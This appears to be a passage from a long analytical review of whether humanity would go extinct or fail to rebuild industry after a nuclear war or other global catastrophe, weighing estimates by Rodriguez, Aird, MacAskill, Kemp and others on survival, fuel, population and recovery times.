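Radiation is less of a threat to the species than people often suppose. An older study of a 10,000-megaton nuclear war found that fallout could kill any adult across about 30% of the Northern Hemisphere's land. Rodriguez puts today's American and Russian arsenals at about 2,500 megatons, which would reduce that area to 7.5% if it shrinks in proportion. That could still include the homes of billions, since 95% of people live on a tenth of the land. Meltdowns at some of the world's 440 or so power reactors might add contamination, but Australia has only one reactor.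 Fallout also becomes much less dangerous over the first weeks and months.

### Whether the fighting would stop

Rodriguez does expect violence. Unlike the victims of ordinary disasters, four billion people with a few months of food could not count on outside help. She thinks armed groups would seize supplies and kill their rivals or leave them to starve, until the population fell to hundreds of millions or fewer.

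She expects most of the fighting to subside at that point, because once the remaining food and land can support everyone left, attacking a neighbour is more dangerous than sharing. Killing everyone with conventional weapons would also take a long time. The Second World War killed about 75 million people, less than a tenth of the 800 million who survive at first in her nuclear case.

People might also fight for so long that they neglect to plant and, by the time they stop, have eaten the food they needed to reach a harvest. Rodriguez told Wiblin and Harris that she could think of conflicts that petered out when people ran short of necessities, but none in which people kept fighting regardless. She mentioned European wars during the Black Death, though this example is not very strong, because the Hundred Years' War outlasted the plague. More importantly, extinction would require every group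 in the world to make the same mistake, including those on islands with nobody to fight.

Michael Aird, a researcher who commented on Rodriguez's post, doubts that violence would end so neatly. Leaders often fight for power, and people fight for revenge, which many survivors would want if an attack had killed billions. Another reader raised the security dilemma, in which two groups that both want peace go to war because each fears that the other will strike first. But Aird agrees that fighting without weapons of mass destruction is unlikely to kill everyone. Persistent conflict would make lasting disorder, and therefore regression, more likely, but it wouldn't add much to the chance of extinction.

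There is more disagreement about weapons of mass destruction. Rodriguez finds it hard to imagine that people barely able to feed themselves could launch a nuclear missile. Scattered bands would make poor targets, and a disease would spread slowly among people who rarely travelled. But she thinks a single attack or its side effects might kill everyone, including the attackers, if all the survivors lived in one small region, such as part of Australia.

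Aird answers that people who have lost their power stations may get them back, so their poverty might keep them from using such weapons for only months, years or decades. They could regain that ability before anyone had rebuilt treaties, chains of command or a balance of power. He adds that a partial collapse is more likely than the total one Rodriguez defines, and might be more dangerous because some groups would still have working weapons.

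The size of the arsenals limits this danger for now. Shulman (2020), in *Comment on "Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction"*, agrees that today's nuclear weapons are very unlikely to cause extinction directly. If the full stockpile probably wouldn't kill everyone, whatever remained after a war probably wouldn't either. But he warns that arsenals could grow. The world had over 70,000 nuclear weapons at the peak of the Cold War and about 14,000 when he wrote, and it is now rich enough to build far more.

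### The arithmetic of separate groups

Rodriguez's strongest argument is that survivors would live in many separate places. If there are *n* groups and each has an independent probability *p* of dying out, the chance that all die out is *p*ⁿ, which becomes very small when *n* is large, even if *p* is close to one.

| How 800,000 survivors are divided | Chance that each group dies out | Chance that all die out |
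|---|---|---|
| 800 groups of 1,000 | 99% | 1 in 3,100 |
| 80 groups of 10,000 | 90% | 1 in 4,600 |
| 80 groups of 10,000 | 99% | 45% |
| 8 groups of 100,000 | 80% | 17% |
| 8 groups of 100,000 | 99% | 92% |

These match her figures, which she rounds to 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 5,000 in the first two rows. In the nuclear case, she mistakenly divides 800 million people into 800 groups of 100,000, which accounts for only 80 million of them. There would be 8,000 such groups, and if each had a 99% chance of dying out, the chance of losing them all would be effectively zero, so correcting the mistake strengthens her conclusion.

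Rodriguez considers 90% the highest plausible chance of dying out for a group of 10,000 people, and 80% the highest for a group of 100,000. Oddly, these figures imply that gathering people into larger groups raises the chance of extinction from 1 in 4,600 to about 1 in 6, even though each group is safer, because there are fewer groups. If a group of 100,000 were ten independent communities of 10,000, each with a 90% chance of dying out, the chance that all ten died out would be 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. By putting it at 80%, she in effect assumes that the fates of people in the same group are linked.

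The same thing can happen on a world scale. Let *q* be the chance that one shared cause, such as a disease that reaches every settlement, kills all the groups. If the groups are otherwise independent, the total is:

P(all die out) = *q* + (1 − *q*) × *p*ⁿ

The probability of extinction can never be lower than *q*. If *q* is 5% and there are 80 groups, each with a 90% chance of dying out, the probability is 5.02%. Dividing the same people into 800 groups, each still with a 90% chance of dying out, would lower it only to 5.00%.

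A shared cause may be a physical event, or it may be that we are wrong about how hard survival would be. Suppose we are 95% confident that each of 80 groups has a 90% chance of dying out, but allow a 5% chance that the true figure is 99.9%. The chance that all die out is then about 4.6%, nearly all of it from the possibility that we have misjudged the conditions. This may be why Rodriguez's final estimates are so much higher than her group calculations. She accepts that a nuclear winter would affect everyone to some degree, and that survivors might share shock and distrust.

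Natural disasters in the past century came nowhere near killing every group at once. In the deadliest year, 1931, they killed over 3.5 million people, just under 0.2% of the world's population. A pathogen engineered to persist in the environment and AI systems that hunted down survivors seem more plausible causes, but neither has any precedent. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a literature review, argues that human extinction would require events that have been very improbable historically or have never happened, which leaves deep uncertainty. The independent-groups calculation is good evidence that local misfortunes would not add up to extinction, but it does not help estimate *q*.

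### How small a population can persist

The minimum viable population is the smallest group likely to persist despite inbreeding, accidents and uneven births. Rodriguez uses a range of 100 to 1,000 people, with a reasonable balance of the sexes. Eight hundred people would be 0.00001% of today's world population.

Published estimates of the smallest viable population range from about a hundred to several thousand people, largely because researchers are answering different questions. Some consider only genes. A population loses roughly 1/(2*N*) of its genetic variation each generation, where *N* is its effective size, the number of people in an idealised population that would lose variation at the same rate. Over ten generations, a population with an effective size of 50 loses about 10% of its variation, while one with an effective size of 500 loses about 1%. Under a long-standing rule in conservation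 biology, a population therefore needs an effective size of 50 to avoid harmful inbreeding in the short run and 500 to remain adaptable in the long run.

The effective size of a wild population is often only about a tenth of the number of animals, since many never breed and a few produce most of the young. An effective size of 500 could therefore mean 5,000 animals. Other researchers include droughts, epidemics and runs of bad luck in their estimates, since these matter even when the genes are healthy. A 2007 review by Lochran Traill and colleagues covered 212 species and found a median minimum viable population of about 4,200. The minimum also depends on how much safety one wants, since a population that is 90% likely to last a century can be much smaller than one that is 99% likely to last a thousand years.

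Aird notes that Rodriguez's figure mainly concerns genetic diversity, so it is too low as a guide to whether a lone settlement could survive bad harvests. Yet a population below that figure would not be certain to die out. Rodriguez gives the example of Ashkenazi Jews, some ten million people descended from about 350 ancestors who lived 600 to 800 years ago. They have higher rates of several inherited diseases, but their numbers grew rapidly. Those ancestors lived among much larger populations with farms and markets, so the case shows that people can recover from a genetic bottleneck, but it is much weaker evidence that 350 people could survive alone.

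A total of 800,000 survivors would be far above any of these thresholds, but they might be in 80,000 bands of ten. Rodriguez calculates that if the bands were spread evenly over the world's land, each would have to search an area about the size of Oxfordshire to find another. For groups of 100, the area would be about the size of the San Francisco Bay Area. Roads, rivers and abandoned cities would draw people together, and survivors could light beacons or repair radios. She also expects some to drive, assuming that petrol keeps for five years, though a reader put its shelf life at three to six months.

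Her calculation ignores mountains and oceans and assumes that people want to meet, but fear of infection might keep them apart for years. This would cause extinction only if almost every band avoided all the others for a generation. She thinks people would overcome their fear well before then because of the advantages of trade and shared work.

### Whether humanity has been this small before

If our ancestors once survived in very small numbers, that would be some evidence that people could do so again. In 2023, Wangjie Hu and colleagues estimated in *Science*, using the genomes of 3,154 living people, that the ancestral population fell to about 1,280 breeding individuals around 930,000 years ago and stayed near that level for some 117,000 years.

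Other geneticists soon challenged the result. Trevor Cousins and Arun Durvasula found insufficient evidence for a severe bottleneck at that time, and Yun Deng, Rasmus Nielsen and Yun Song concluded that it was probably a statistical artefact. The better-known theory that the eruption of the Toba supervolcano nearly wiped out humanity about 74,000 years ago is also contested.

Even if the bottleneck was real, it would be ambiguous evidence. It would show that a small population can last for more than 100,000 years, but also that our ancestors came close to disappearing. We could find such a record only in a species that survived. Those people had also grown up learning to live from the land, unlike most of us. The case that survivors would persist doesn't depend on this study, and would be only slightly weaker if the critics are right.

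### How often disasters get that large

The chance of extinction also depends on how disaster sizes are distributed. *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, a 2008 chapter by the economist Robin Hanson, considers this question. A reader identified the chapter as the origin of Rodriguez's figure for the minimum viable population. Hanson starts by observing that many kinds of disaster follow a power law, in which the chance of exceeding a size *x* is proportional to *x*^(−α). For deaths in wars, he uses an exponent α of about 0.41. The chance that a war exceeds a given death toll then falls to 39% of its previous value when that toll is multiplied by ten, since 10^(−0.41) is 0.39. Each tenfold range of sizes contributes almost four times as many expected deaths as the one below it, so most of the expected deaths come from the largest wars.

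A power law has no upper limit, but a war can't kill more people than are alive. Extended without a limit, the power law for war deaths would imply that 39% of wars killing at least a tenth of humanity would be large enough to kill everyone. Hanson therefore has to consider what happens as the death toll approaches the whole population. He also adds deaths from social collapse. A modern economy depends on a careful match between workers, machines and institutions, so a large disruption can reduce production by much more than the direct damage suggests.

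In his model, the chance of extinction depends on how much people differ in their ability to survive. If everyone were equally vulnerable, a disaster slightly worse than one that killed most people would kill everyone. If some people were much harder to kill, a few would survive even an enormous disaster, which is why he proposes refuges. Rodriguez's evidence about farmers, fishing communities and remote places suggests that people differ greatly. The exponent is weak evidence about disasters this large, because even the Second World War killed only about 3% of the people alive, and nothing in the data shows that the pattern continues to 90%.

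Grilo combines Rodriguez's ranges with Metaculus predictions of how likely each kind of catastrophe is to kill more than 10% or 95% of humanity this century. He estimates a 0.30% chance of extinction from nuclear war and 0.22% from engineered pathogens. In the predictions he uses, each has about a 9.6% chance of killing more than 10% of humanity.

His totals appear too high on his own assumptions. He draws straight lines between Rodriguez's estimates and says he takes the average for each range of deaths. For disasters that kill more than 95% of people, those lines average about 14% when both infrastructure and climate are damaged and 0.2% when neither is, but he reports 55% and 25%. Wars that kill less than 10% of humanity also account for a sixth of his nuclear risk. The chance of extinction after a nuclear catastrophe is about 1% once the averages are corrected and those wars are excluded.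 For engineered pathogens, it is below 0.1%.

The superforecasters' medians implied about 2% and 1%. So two quite different methods give similar answers, at least for nuclear war, though both depend on guesswork. The chance of extinction would be higher if industry were also lost worldwide, because industry would survive many catastrophes above the 10% threshold.

### Second disasters and slow decline

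Rodriguez's estimates cover only about a generation. Aird considers less direct routes to extinction at least as worrying, and a low chance of direct extinction doesn't rule them out.

One such route is a second disaster, such as a supervolcanic eruption or asteroid impact while the population is still tiny. When Wiblin and Harris asked Rodriguez about this, she said she thinks an unrelated disaster within ten years of the first is exceedingly improbable, so the risk becomes serious only if recovery takes a very long time. She expects recovery to take a couple of thousand years at most.

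The age of our species can be used to roughly estimate the risk over such a period. If humans have survived for 200,000 years, the rule of thumb used earlier for rare events gives a highest plausible natural extinction risk of 3 in 200,000 a year, or about 3% over two thousand years and 14% over ten thousand. The true risk could be far smaller. But these limits may be too low for survivors who all lived in one region, or who had inherited dangerous pathogens and weapons that early humans never faced.

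A second disaster may also be connected to the first. A nuclear war could lead to an epidemic among hungry refugees, or to another war over the land that could still grow food. Rodriguez worries about a longer sequence, in which civilisation recovers, builds dangerous weapons and collapses again. Each round would take time, and eventually a natural disaster might strike while humanity was weakened by a collapse.

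The other route to extinction is a slow decline, in which deaths might exceed births because of disease, poor soil or repeated raids. A population of 800,000 that shrank by 1% a year would still number about 290,000 after a century and would take some 665 years to fall below 1,000. A population of ten million would take over 900 years. If the survivors also lacked industry and lasting states, their world would meet the definition of regression for centuries before they died out.

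## Judging whether survivors would rebuild

The last factor in the chain, *N*, is the chance that survivors who are already poor and disordered don't recover within a century. If they recover sooner, the loss of industry counts as an interruption rather than regression. To recover, they would only need something like the factories, railways and power stations of 1920.

Sienicki and Sienicki point out that anyone estimating recovery has to specify the collapse it starts from. The collapse considered here ends industry but leaves tens or hundreds of millions of people farming. Some published estimates start from a deeper collapse, to hunting and gathering, so they are too pessimistic for this case.

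### From farming to electricity

Most survivors would already be farming, so their first task would be to grow enough surplus food that some people could do other work. In her study of recovery, which draws heavily on Lewis Dartnell's book *The Knowledge*, Luisa Rodriguez writes that the methods of the British agricultural revolution would let one farm worker support five other people. These methods, such as rotating crops, returning manure to the soil and sowing with a simple seed drill, depend more on knowledge than on equipment.

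Survivors would inherit livestock and crop varieties that took thousands of years to breed, but they would lack fertiliser. Nitrogen can come from manure and potassium from wood ash, but phosphorus is harder to replace because much of it washes off the fields. Crushed bones would be enough for small farms, and they work better when treated with sulphuric acid. Miners have already taken most of the sulphur from easily reached volcanic deposits, so people would have to extract it from pyrite to make the acid. Rodriguez thinks there is enough phosphorus left for several centuries. One of her readers replied that mining companies dig the easiest deposits first, so phosphate rock would cost a rebuilding society much more than it cost us.

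Smiths after a catastrophe would have a large advantage over their predecessors, who had to smelt ore, because abandoned cities would hold vast amounts of refined steel, copper and aluminium. In the 1980s a machinist built an entire metalworking shop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap, and others have since done the same. Surviving tools would also save time. The first precise metal screw thread took 200 to 300 years of gradual improvement to make, but anyone who finds a good one can use it to cut more. The buildings would last less well. The philosopher William MacAskill points out in the endnotes to *What We Owe the Future* that modern reinforced concrete starts to degrade after only twenty years.

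Workshops soon need materials from far away, such as natural rubber, which comes from only a few parts of the tropics. Survivors would have old harbours and road beds, but a speaker quoted in the Long Now Foundation's *how hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch* says that an aqueduct is worthless without a society to maintain it. Trade also needs some protection from robbers, which is why the chain conditions *N* on lasting disorder. An estimate of how quickly peaceful, well-governed survivors could rebuild would be too optimistic for a world without lasting states.

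Survivors' towns would probably be healthier than towns were in 1700. World life expectancy rose from about 35 years in 1800 to over 70 today, and Rodriguez attributes much of the gain to simple measures. People who understood germs could dig latrines away from wells, make soap from plant oil and ash, and treat diarrhoea with sugar, salt and clean water. Penicillin would take longer, although the mould that produces it is common.

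Survivors could build waterwheels and windmills with basic tools and connect them to generators. During the Bosnian War, civilians made floating generators out of car alternators. Researchers fitted a generator to a traditional windmill and got more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year. The average American uses about 90,000 kilowatt-hours of energy a year in all forms and the average European about 40,000, so the windmill supplied roughly as much as one person in a rich country uses. That much power could light a village or run a machine shop. Making steel and cement for millions of people would take far more energy, most of it as heat.

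### What books can teach

The world has about 2.6 million libraries. Rodriguez counts about 700,000 in countries with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear ally, while MacAskill, citing limited data, gives a minimum of 230,000. Rodriguez expects about 80,000 to be in countries with very dry regions, where paper can last for centuries. After the Second World War, Harvard's president, James Conant, asked his chief librarian what it would take to microfilm the record of civilisation and bury copies around the country. The librarian drew up a plan for 500,000 volumes, but the two dropped it, partly because they expected the libraries in university towns to survive a nuclear war.

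Practical skill is easier to lose than written facts. The people of the Torres Islands, in Vanuatu, stopped being able to build seaworthy canoes and were cut off for generations. Tasmania became an island about 12,000 years ago, and over several thousand years its inhabitants gave up bone tools and fishing. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich attributes such losses to small populations. Most pupils end up slightly worse than their teacher, but in a large population a few do better and others copy them. In a small population, a generation may pass before anyone does better, and by then the skill has declined.

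Rodriguez answers that these islanders had no books. Her other example is less reassuring. European builders mostly lost the art of making concrete until 1824, even though the Pantheon was still standing in Rome and monks had copied a treatise by the Roman architect Vitruvius that described the ingredients. A few Latin manuscripts were evidently not enough, though survivors of a modern collapse would have many more copies, in languages they could read.

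The number of survivors matters more for rebuilding than for extinction. Tens of millions of people in contact with one another would be unlikely to lose skills as Tasmania did, but the same number scattered among isolated valleys might lose many before anyone reopened the roads, especially those learned mainly by watching, such as surgery or toolmaking.

### The dispute over fuel

Coal was central to the first industrial revolution. British ironmasters replaced charcoal with coke (baked coal). The chapter *wood to coal* recounts how Matthew Boulton and James Watt then built almost 500 steam engines to pump water and power mills. Survivors would have to repeat some of this without the most accessible fuel, which earlier generations had already taken.

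Dartnell (2015) gives the best-known statement of the problem in *Could we reboot a modern civilisation without fossil fuels?* Early steam engines burned a lot of coal for the work they did, and Dartnell asks whether anyone would have had the chance to test such wasteful prototypes without coal that was easy to mine. He also doubts that a society could learn to make the closely fitting parts of a petrol engine without practising on steam engines first. Survivors would have the finished designs, so they could skip the worst prototypes, but they would still have to learn to make the parts.

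Dartnell can imagine a society that goes from windmills and waterwheels to hydroelectric dams and runs its transport on electric trains and trams. But electricity solves only half of the problem, because making iron, brick, cement and glass takes intense heat. Mirrors that concentrate sunlight struggle to reach the temperature of a blast furnace, and they work well only in sunny places. Dartnell concludes that people would have to burn something, though not necessarily fossil fuel.

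The obvious substitute for coal is charcoal, which burns hotter. In *Re-making a post-apocalyptic world sans fossil fuels?*, Lall (2015) argues that a small population could smelt iron with charcoal, as Brazilian ironworks still do. British ironmasters also used charcoal before they changed to coke. But forests grow slowly and compete with farms for land, which limits how much iron a society can make this way.

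MacAskill questions whether survivors would be short of coal. In 2010 the world's surface mines had reserves holding about 7,800 exajoules of energy (an exajoule is a billion billion joules). People burned about 7,400 exajoules of fossil fuel between 1800 and 1980. A single mine in Wyoming, North Antelope Rochelle, holds 24 exajoules, while the whole world used 44 from 1800 to 1850. The figure of 44 must leave out firewood, which supplied far more energy than coal in those years, but coal is the right comparison here.

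These totals overstate what survivors could use. Engineers count coal as a surface reserve if modern machines can dig it out, even when it lies under tens of metres of rock. Estimates of coal reserves have also been unreliable. Those published in the 1960s put recoverable hard coal at nearly 2,000 billion tonnes, more than 900 years of production, but later assessments are far lower. Mining since 2010 has also reduced what is left. Even so, if survivors could reach only a tenth of the 7,800 exajoules, they would have about eighteen times as much coal as the world used in the first half of the nineteenth century.

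Some countries industrialised without much coal. MacAskill's examples are Argentina and Brazil, which at first relied mainly on hydropower, oil and gas, and the Philippines, which began with oil. But all three could buy turbines and drilling equipment from countries that already had industry, which survivors would be unable to do if industry had been lost worldwide.

On balance, a shortage of fuel seems more likely to delay recovery than to prevent it permanently. Even a few decades' delay could matter, since it might push a slow recovery past the hundred-year mark. Location would matter too, because survivors near an Australian open-cast mine could get fuel much more easily than those on a treeless island.

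A second recovery would be harder, because people would have burned the coal that made the first one easier. MacAskill argues that a second recovery might be needed, because one collapse would be evidence that others are likely. Suppose someone is 90% confident that the chance of civilisation collapsing in a century is 1%, but allows a 10% chance that it is really 40%. They should put the chance of a collapse at about 5%. If one then happens, the 40% estimate becomes much more plausible, and the chance they should give to another collapse after recovery rises to about 33%.

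### Whether the first industrial revolution was luck

The last ice age ended about 11,700 years ago, and within a few thousand years people in several parts of the world had independently begun farming. This suggests that farming arises fairly readily in a suitable climate. The industrial revolution happened only once, in eighteenth-century Britain, so there is no similar evidence that survivors' descendants would industrialise if they had to start again.

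The economic historian Joel Mokyr argues in *A Culture of Growth* (2016) that the Industrial Revolution depended on unusual conditions. In early modern Europe, scholars and inventors came to believe that knowledge of nature could improve ordinary life, and they shared their findings across many countries by letter and in print. Because the continent was politically divided, a thinker in trouble with one ruler could find shelter with another. China and the Islamic world had long traditions of learning and invention but did not develop the same combination. If Mokyr is right, a society could farm, trade and write books for thousands of years without industrializing.

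Other historians think industry came close to appearing elsewhere. Under the Song dynasty, from 960, China had blast furnaces, printing with movable type and water-powered textile machines, and its iron output soared. Growth stalled in the thirteenth century as the dynasty fell. On this view, China mainly lacked luck. MacAskill notes, against this view, that people in the Americas had farmed for thousands of years by 1500 and were nowhere near industrial technology. We can't know what they would have done without European conquest. We also can't know whether other countries would have industrialised independently, because they could copy Britain before they had time to do so.

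Whichever side is right about the eighteenth century, survivors would already know that engines, vaccines and electric motors are possible. Inventors in 1700 had to discover what could be made, and most of their attempts failed. MacAskill thinks that because of this knowledge, survivors would, on balance, face fewer barriers to industrialization than people did the first time.

Survivors would inherit perhaps the rarest of the conditions in Mokyr's theory, the belief that science can improve life. They would have to rebuild the network that spread discoveries, which depended on printers, postal routes and patrons with money. Political division might help, as it did in Europe, but Europe's rivals were lasting states with universities and courts, and rival bands of raiders would not offer inventors much protection.

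Survivors might also refuse to rebuild, particularly if they blamed technology for the disaster. Rodriguez thinks this would delay recovery slightly at most, because a longer delay would require every group in the world to keep refusing. A group that started using cannons again would have an obvious advantage over its neighbours.

### Whether the population would grow back

Industry needs customers and specialists, so a population that stayed small would rebuild more slowly. It would also be more likely to remain under the one-billion limit for regression. In *Population After a Catastrophe*, a researcher at CEARCH, a group that compares ways of doing good, argues that the population would probably not return to its present size.

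The argument starts from the causes of small families, some of which are economic. Parents today can get contraception, expect their children to survive and have pensions for old age. A catastrophe would remove much of this, so births should rise. Other causes are cultural, including women's education, religion and ideas about how much care each child deserves, and these may persist. The researcher suggests that a woman who had planned to have one or two children wouldn't want five because the power supply had failed.

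If women had an average of four children who lived to adulthood, the population would double each generation and could grow from one billion to eight billion in three generations. If society rebuilds quickly, the researcher expects fertility to fall again well before the population reaches eight billion. If it rebuilds slowly, the population might grow at about the rate it did between the years 1000 and 1500. At that rate, growing from one billion to eight billion would take about 2,000 years.

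One reader doubted that losing 90% of the population would lead to a pre-industrial society everywhere, and suggested checking whether births had increased after disasters such as the Black Death. The researcher had considered that case, along with famines in Ireland and China, but thought them poor guides because families there were still large at the time. In China, births fell during the famine around 1960 and rose sharply afterwards, but within a few years fertility was falling again, from 5.7 children per woman in 1970 to 2.8 in 1980.

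Another objection, from a reader of Rodriguez's study, is that low fertility corrects itself. Groups with larger families make up a growing share of each generation, so their habits should eventually become the norm. The CEARCH researcher replies that children don't always keep their parents' views, and groups tend to become less distinctive as they grow and mix with others. These effects may slow the correction considerably, but they wouldn't necessarily stop it.

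The argument is strongest for a world that recovers quickly, where contraception and schools soon return, and weaker for one that regresses to pre-industrial conditions. The researcher accepts that every known pre-industrial society had high fertility and that fertility would probably rise again if those conditions returned. People without contraception might have more children than they wanted, and farms without machinery need more workers. Many survivors would also be subsistence farmers from countries where large families are still common.

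Whether the population stays under the limit can depend on small differences in family size. If each couple among 500 million survivors raised two children to adulthood, the population would barely change and could stay under a billion for the whole century. With three children per couple, it would pass a billion in two generations.

### How long recovery might take

Rodriguez's study contains the most explicit published estimates. She wrote it in 2019 and 2020 and released it as an incomplete draft in 2022, warning that parts were likely to be substantially wrong. She considers a scenario in which people have lost both industry and farming, and everyone who remembered the world before the catastrophe has died.

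She assumes that farming would return within years, as long as the climate was stable. She bases her estimate for industry on the roughly 10,000 years between the first farms and the first factories. She treats industrialisation as equally likely to begin in any year, with an average wait of 10,000 years, which gives a 90% chance that it takes between 500 and 30,000 years. In a pessimistic version, she assumes that Britain was very lucky and that only one history in ten would have industrialised as soon as ours did, which raises the average wait to 90,000 years.

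Next she estimates how much faster things would go the second time, by multiplying five factors.

| Difference from the first time | Effect on speed |
|---|---|
| Leftover goods, but fewer accessible resources | 0.5–1.5 times |
| Books and surviving knowledge | 1.1–2 times |
| Faster population growth | 1.1–3 times |
| Surviving institutions and values | 5–10 times |
| Distrust of technology | 0.9–1 times |
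| All five together | About 3–90 times |

This reduces the average wait to between 100 and 3,700 years, or 1,000 to 33,000 in the pessimistic version. Most of the improvement comes from institutions and values, the factor she calls very speculative. Without that factor, the combined effect is 0.5 to 9 times, and a wait of 10,000 years becomes 1,100 to 18,000. Survivors could not count on the full benefit of institutions and values, because regression by definition involves a world mostly without lasting states. They might keep some of it, such as respect for scientific method.

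But her factor for books looks too small. If the slow part of history was working out what to build, instructions should speed up rebuilding by more than a factor of two. One reader argued on these grounds that rebuilding would take about 200 years even starting from hunting and gathering, with at most a century to reach the level of ancient Athens and another to copy the machines found in books and ruins. A second reader expected most technology to reach a level well into the twentieth century within ten years, and suggested comparing survivors with poor countries that have caught up quickly. But those countries could buy machines and hire engineers from abroad, and keeping old equipment running is much easier than making new equipment.

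If industrialisation is equally likely to begin in any year, the average wait determines the chance that it begins within the century that matters for regression.

| Average wait | Where the figure comes from | Chance of industry within 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | Rodriguez's most optimistic figure | 63% |
| 200 years | The first reader's estimate, treated as an average | 39% |
| 1,000 years | Fastest in her pessimistic version | 10% |
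| 3,700 years | Slowest in her main version | 3% |
| 33,000 years | Slowest in her pessimistic version | 0.3% |

The assumption of a constant yearly chance is doubtful. Survivors who remembered factories would be much more likely to rebuild them than their great-grandchildren would, so the chance should be highest in the first few decades and then fall. These survivors would also start with farms, so the table is too pessimistic for them. Even allowing for that, most of the figures imply that recovery would more likely than not take over a century. Lasting disorder would add to *N*, which is probably above a half, but the evidence doesn't narrow it much further.

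Estimates of the chance that industry eventually returns are much higher. Rodriguez compares her recovery times with the natural risk of extinction. If that risk is one in 870,000 a year, a limit based on the long survival of the genus *Homo*, the chance of recovery is between 97% and 99.99%. If it is one in 14,000, a limit based only on the age of our own species, the range is 32% to 99%. The calculation assumes that only extinction can prevent recovery. Another reader pointed out that expensive fuel might instead trap survivors in an economy that never grows faster than the population, with nothing to spare for building factories.

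By 2022 Rodriguez thought permanent stagnation was somewhat more likely than when she wrote, mainly because extreme global warming could make farming difficult for hundreds of thousands of years. MacAskill is less worried. He calculates that even with fifteen degrees of warming, temperatures in North America, Europe and China would stay below the level that kills the main crops.

Other guesses about permanent failure differ by a factor of ten. A commenter assessing whether to buy coal mines to save the coal for survivors assumed a 5% chance that industry would never return after a collapse. He thought doubling the remaining fossil fuel would remove only a twentieth of that risk. In their tentative sketch, Baum and colleagues gave a farming society roughly equal chances of regaining industry and never doing so.

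### A simulation of collapse and recovery

In *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026) used a computer model to follow civilisations through repeated collapses in ten possible futures, each lasting 1,000 years. They wanted to know how much of that time a civilisation would be technologically active, partly because an inactive one would be harder to detect from another planet.

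Each simulated society has a level of technology and a stock of resources. In every active year, technology rises and the stock falls, each by a fixed amount. The society collapses when the stock runs out or when a disaster strikes, and disasters have a set chance of happening each year. Technology then drops to a given fraction of its former level and the stock drops to zero. Nothing changes for a set number of idle years. After that, a fixed share of the original stock returns and the society becomes active again.

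The researchers ran each scenario 200 times with slightly different values.

| Scenario | Starting stock | Used per year | Idle years after a collapse | Share of stock restored | Time active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Age | 2,400 | 0 | None | All | 100% |
| Transhumanism | 2,500 | 0.1 | 20 | 80% | 99% |
| Deus Ex Machina | 900 | 1.3 | 70 | 35% | 91% |
| Ouroboros | 800 | 1.3 | 70 | 35% | 87% |
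| Restoration | 400 | 1.5 | 60 | 20% | 57% |
| Living with the Land | 600 | 2.5 | 100 | 10% | 38% |

The results follow closely from the chosen numbers, as a scenario called Wild West shows. In it, a fragmented, competitive society starts with 700 units of resources and uses 1.5 a year. Without random disasters, the stock lasts 467 years. The society is then idle for 70 years, gets back 10% of its original stock, or 70 units, and uses them up in 47 years. Four of these shorter cycles fit into the remaining time, followed by a last idle period. The active years come to 467 plus four times 47, or about 65% of the total. Random disasters, with a chance of one in 1,000 each year, would lower the average by ending some of the long first periods early.

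The same arithmetic shows why the researchers found that resource use and the share of the stock restored usually mattered most. If Wild West used half as much each year, its first period would last 933 years and it would be active 93% of the time. If it got back 20% of its stock instead of 10%, it would be active 75% of the time. The result also depends on the length of the simulation. After the first collapse, Wild West is active for only 47 years in every 117, so over a much longer period its active time would fall towards 40%.

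Blanco and colleagues suggest that societies could improve their chances of recovery by preparing for it. They mention stores of practical knowledge and the Svalbard Global Seed Vault in Norway, which holds more than a million seed samples. They warn that later generations might not understand what such a store contained, or know that it existed.

These are sensible proposals, but the simulation doesn't test them. The researchers say they chose the recovery values to fit each scenario's story rather than basing them on observation. For example, they assumed that societies under a single ruler recover fairly quickly. In the model, technology has no effect on resources or on the length of the idle period, so a society that keeps 90% of its technology recovers no sooner than one that keeps 20%. The model therefore leaves out the benefit of books, tools and skills, which is the subject of most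 of the argument about rebuilding.

The model also doesn't track population. An idle society becomes active again on schedule whether it has five billion inhabitants or none. Average idle periods range from zero to a hundred years, so nearly every collapse ends by the time it could count as regression. The researchers assumed that recovery would come and roughly when, so their percentages can't be used to estimate *N*.

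## Testing the claim that collapse is the default without AI

The chain of probabilities begins with a catastrophe that forecasters consider unlikely this century. Some writers think this puts the burden of proof in the wrong place. They argue that civilisation is already heading for decline and that only deep reform or luck would prevent it, citing arms races, dangerous inventions, exhausted resources and falling birth rates.

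### Arms races

Luke Kemp told Carrington (2025), in an interview republished as *Give Us Equality or Give Us Death?*, that nobody can put a date on doomsday but that "self-termination is most likely". This is closer to a personal judgement informed by history, though Tangermann reported it as a warning from new research in *Expert Says Collapse of Human Civilization Looks Like the Most Likely Scenario*. On the podcast The Great Simplification, Kemp distinguished forecasting, which produces precise numerical predictions, from foresight, which produces plausible general pictures of the future. The three futures he described there are foresight, and he gave no probabilities for them.

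Kemp seems to use "self-termination" mainly to mean collapse, and Wismayer explains the term as self-inflicted collapse on an unprecedented scale. But Kemp also said that an arms race continued for centuries would end in nuclear war "or something worse", which could include extinction. His publisher Penguin says a future collapse is likely to be "global, swift and irreversible", while his American publisher, summarizing the book, expects a long-lasting collapse and adds that collapse is not necessarily a return to chaos.

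Kemp's argument starts from what he calls Goliath traps, in which people who pursue their own interests produce a result that is bad for everyone. For example, two countries that distrust each other both have a reason to arm, and each then sees the other arming. His second premise is that these races keep producing more dangerous technology. Somebody studying global risks in 1950 would have worried mainly about nuclear weapons, whereas Kemp's colleagues now also study engineered pandemics and climate change. His third premise is that the institutions running the races will not stop by themselves. He concludes that the world will probably destroy itself eventually unless people make those institutions far more democratic.

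Kemp blames states and corporations rather than human nature. In laboratory experiments, people who can talk to one another usually avoid exhausting a shared resource, and the political economist Elinor Ostrom documented many communities that managed theirs well. Kemp thinks states and corporations do worse because they reward people who seek status and power. Yet he notes that rivals cooperate when it suits them, as competing oil companies did when they lobbied against climate policy. If rivals can cooperate for profit, they may also be able to cooperate to avoid a war that would ruin them all. Governments cut nuclear stockpiles by around 80% after the diplomacy of the 1980s. Kemp replies that the stockpiles can grow again while the reasons for arming remain.

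Whether collapse is the default depends heavily on the period considered. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe without AI is 6% over 75 years, the middle of the range suggested by the forecasts, and the yearly risk stays constant. A catastrophe then becomes more likely than not after about 840 years. Kemp could therefore be right about the coming centuries even if the superforecasters are right about this one. If new weapons keep raising the yearly risk, as he expects, a catastrophe would become more likely than not sooner.

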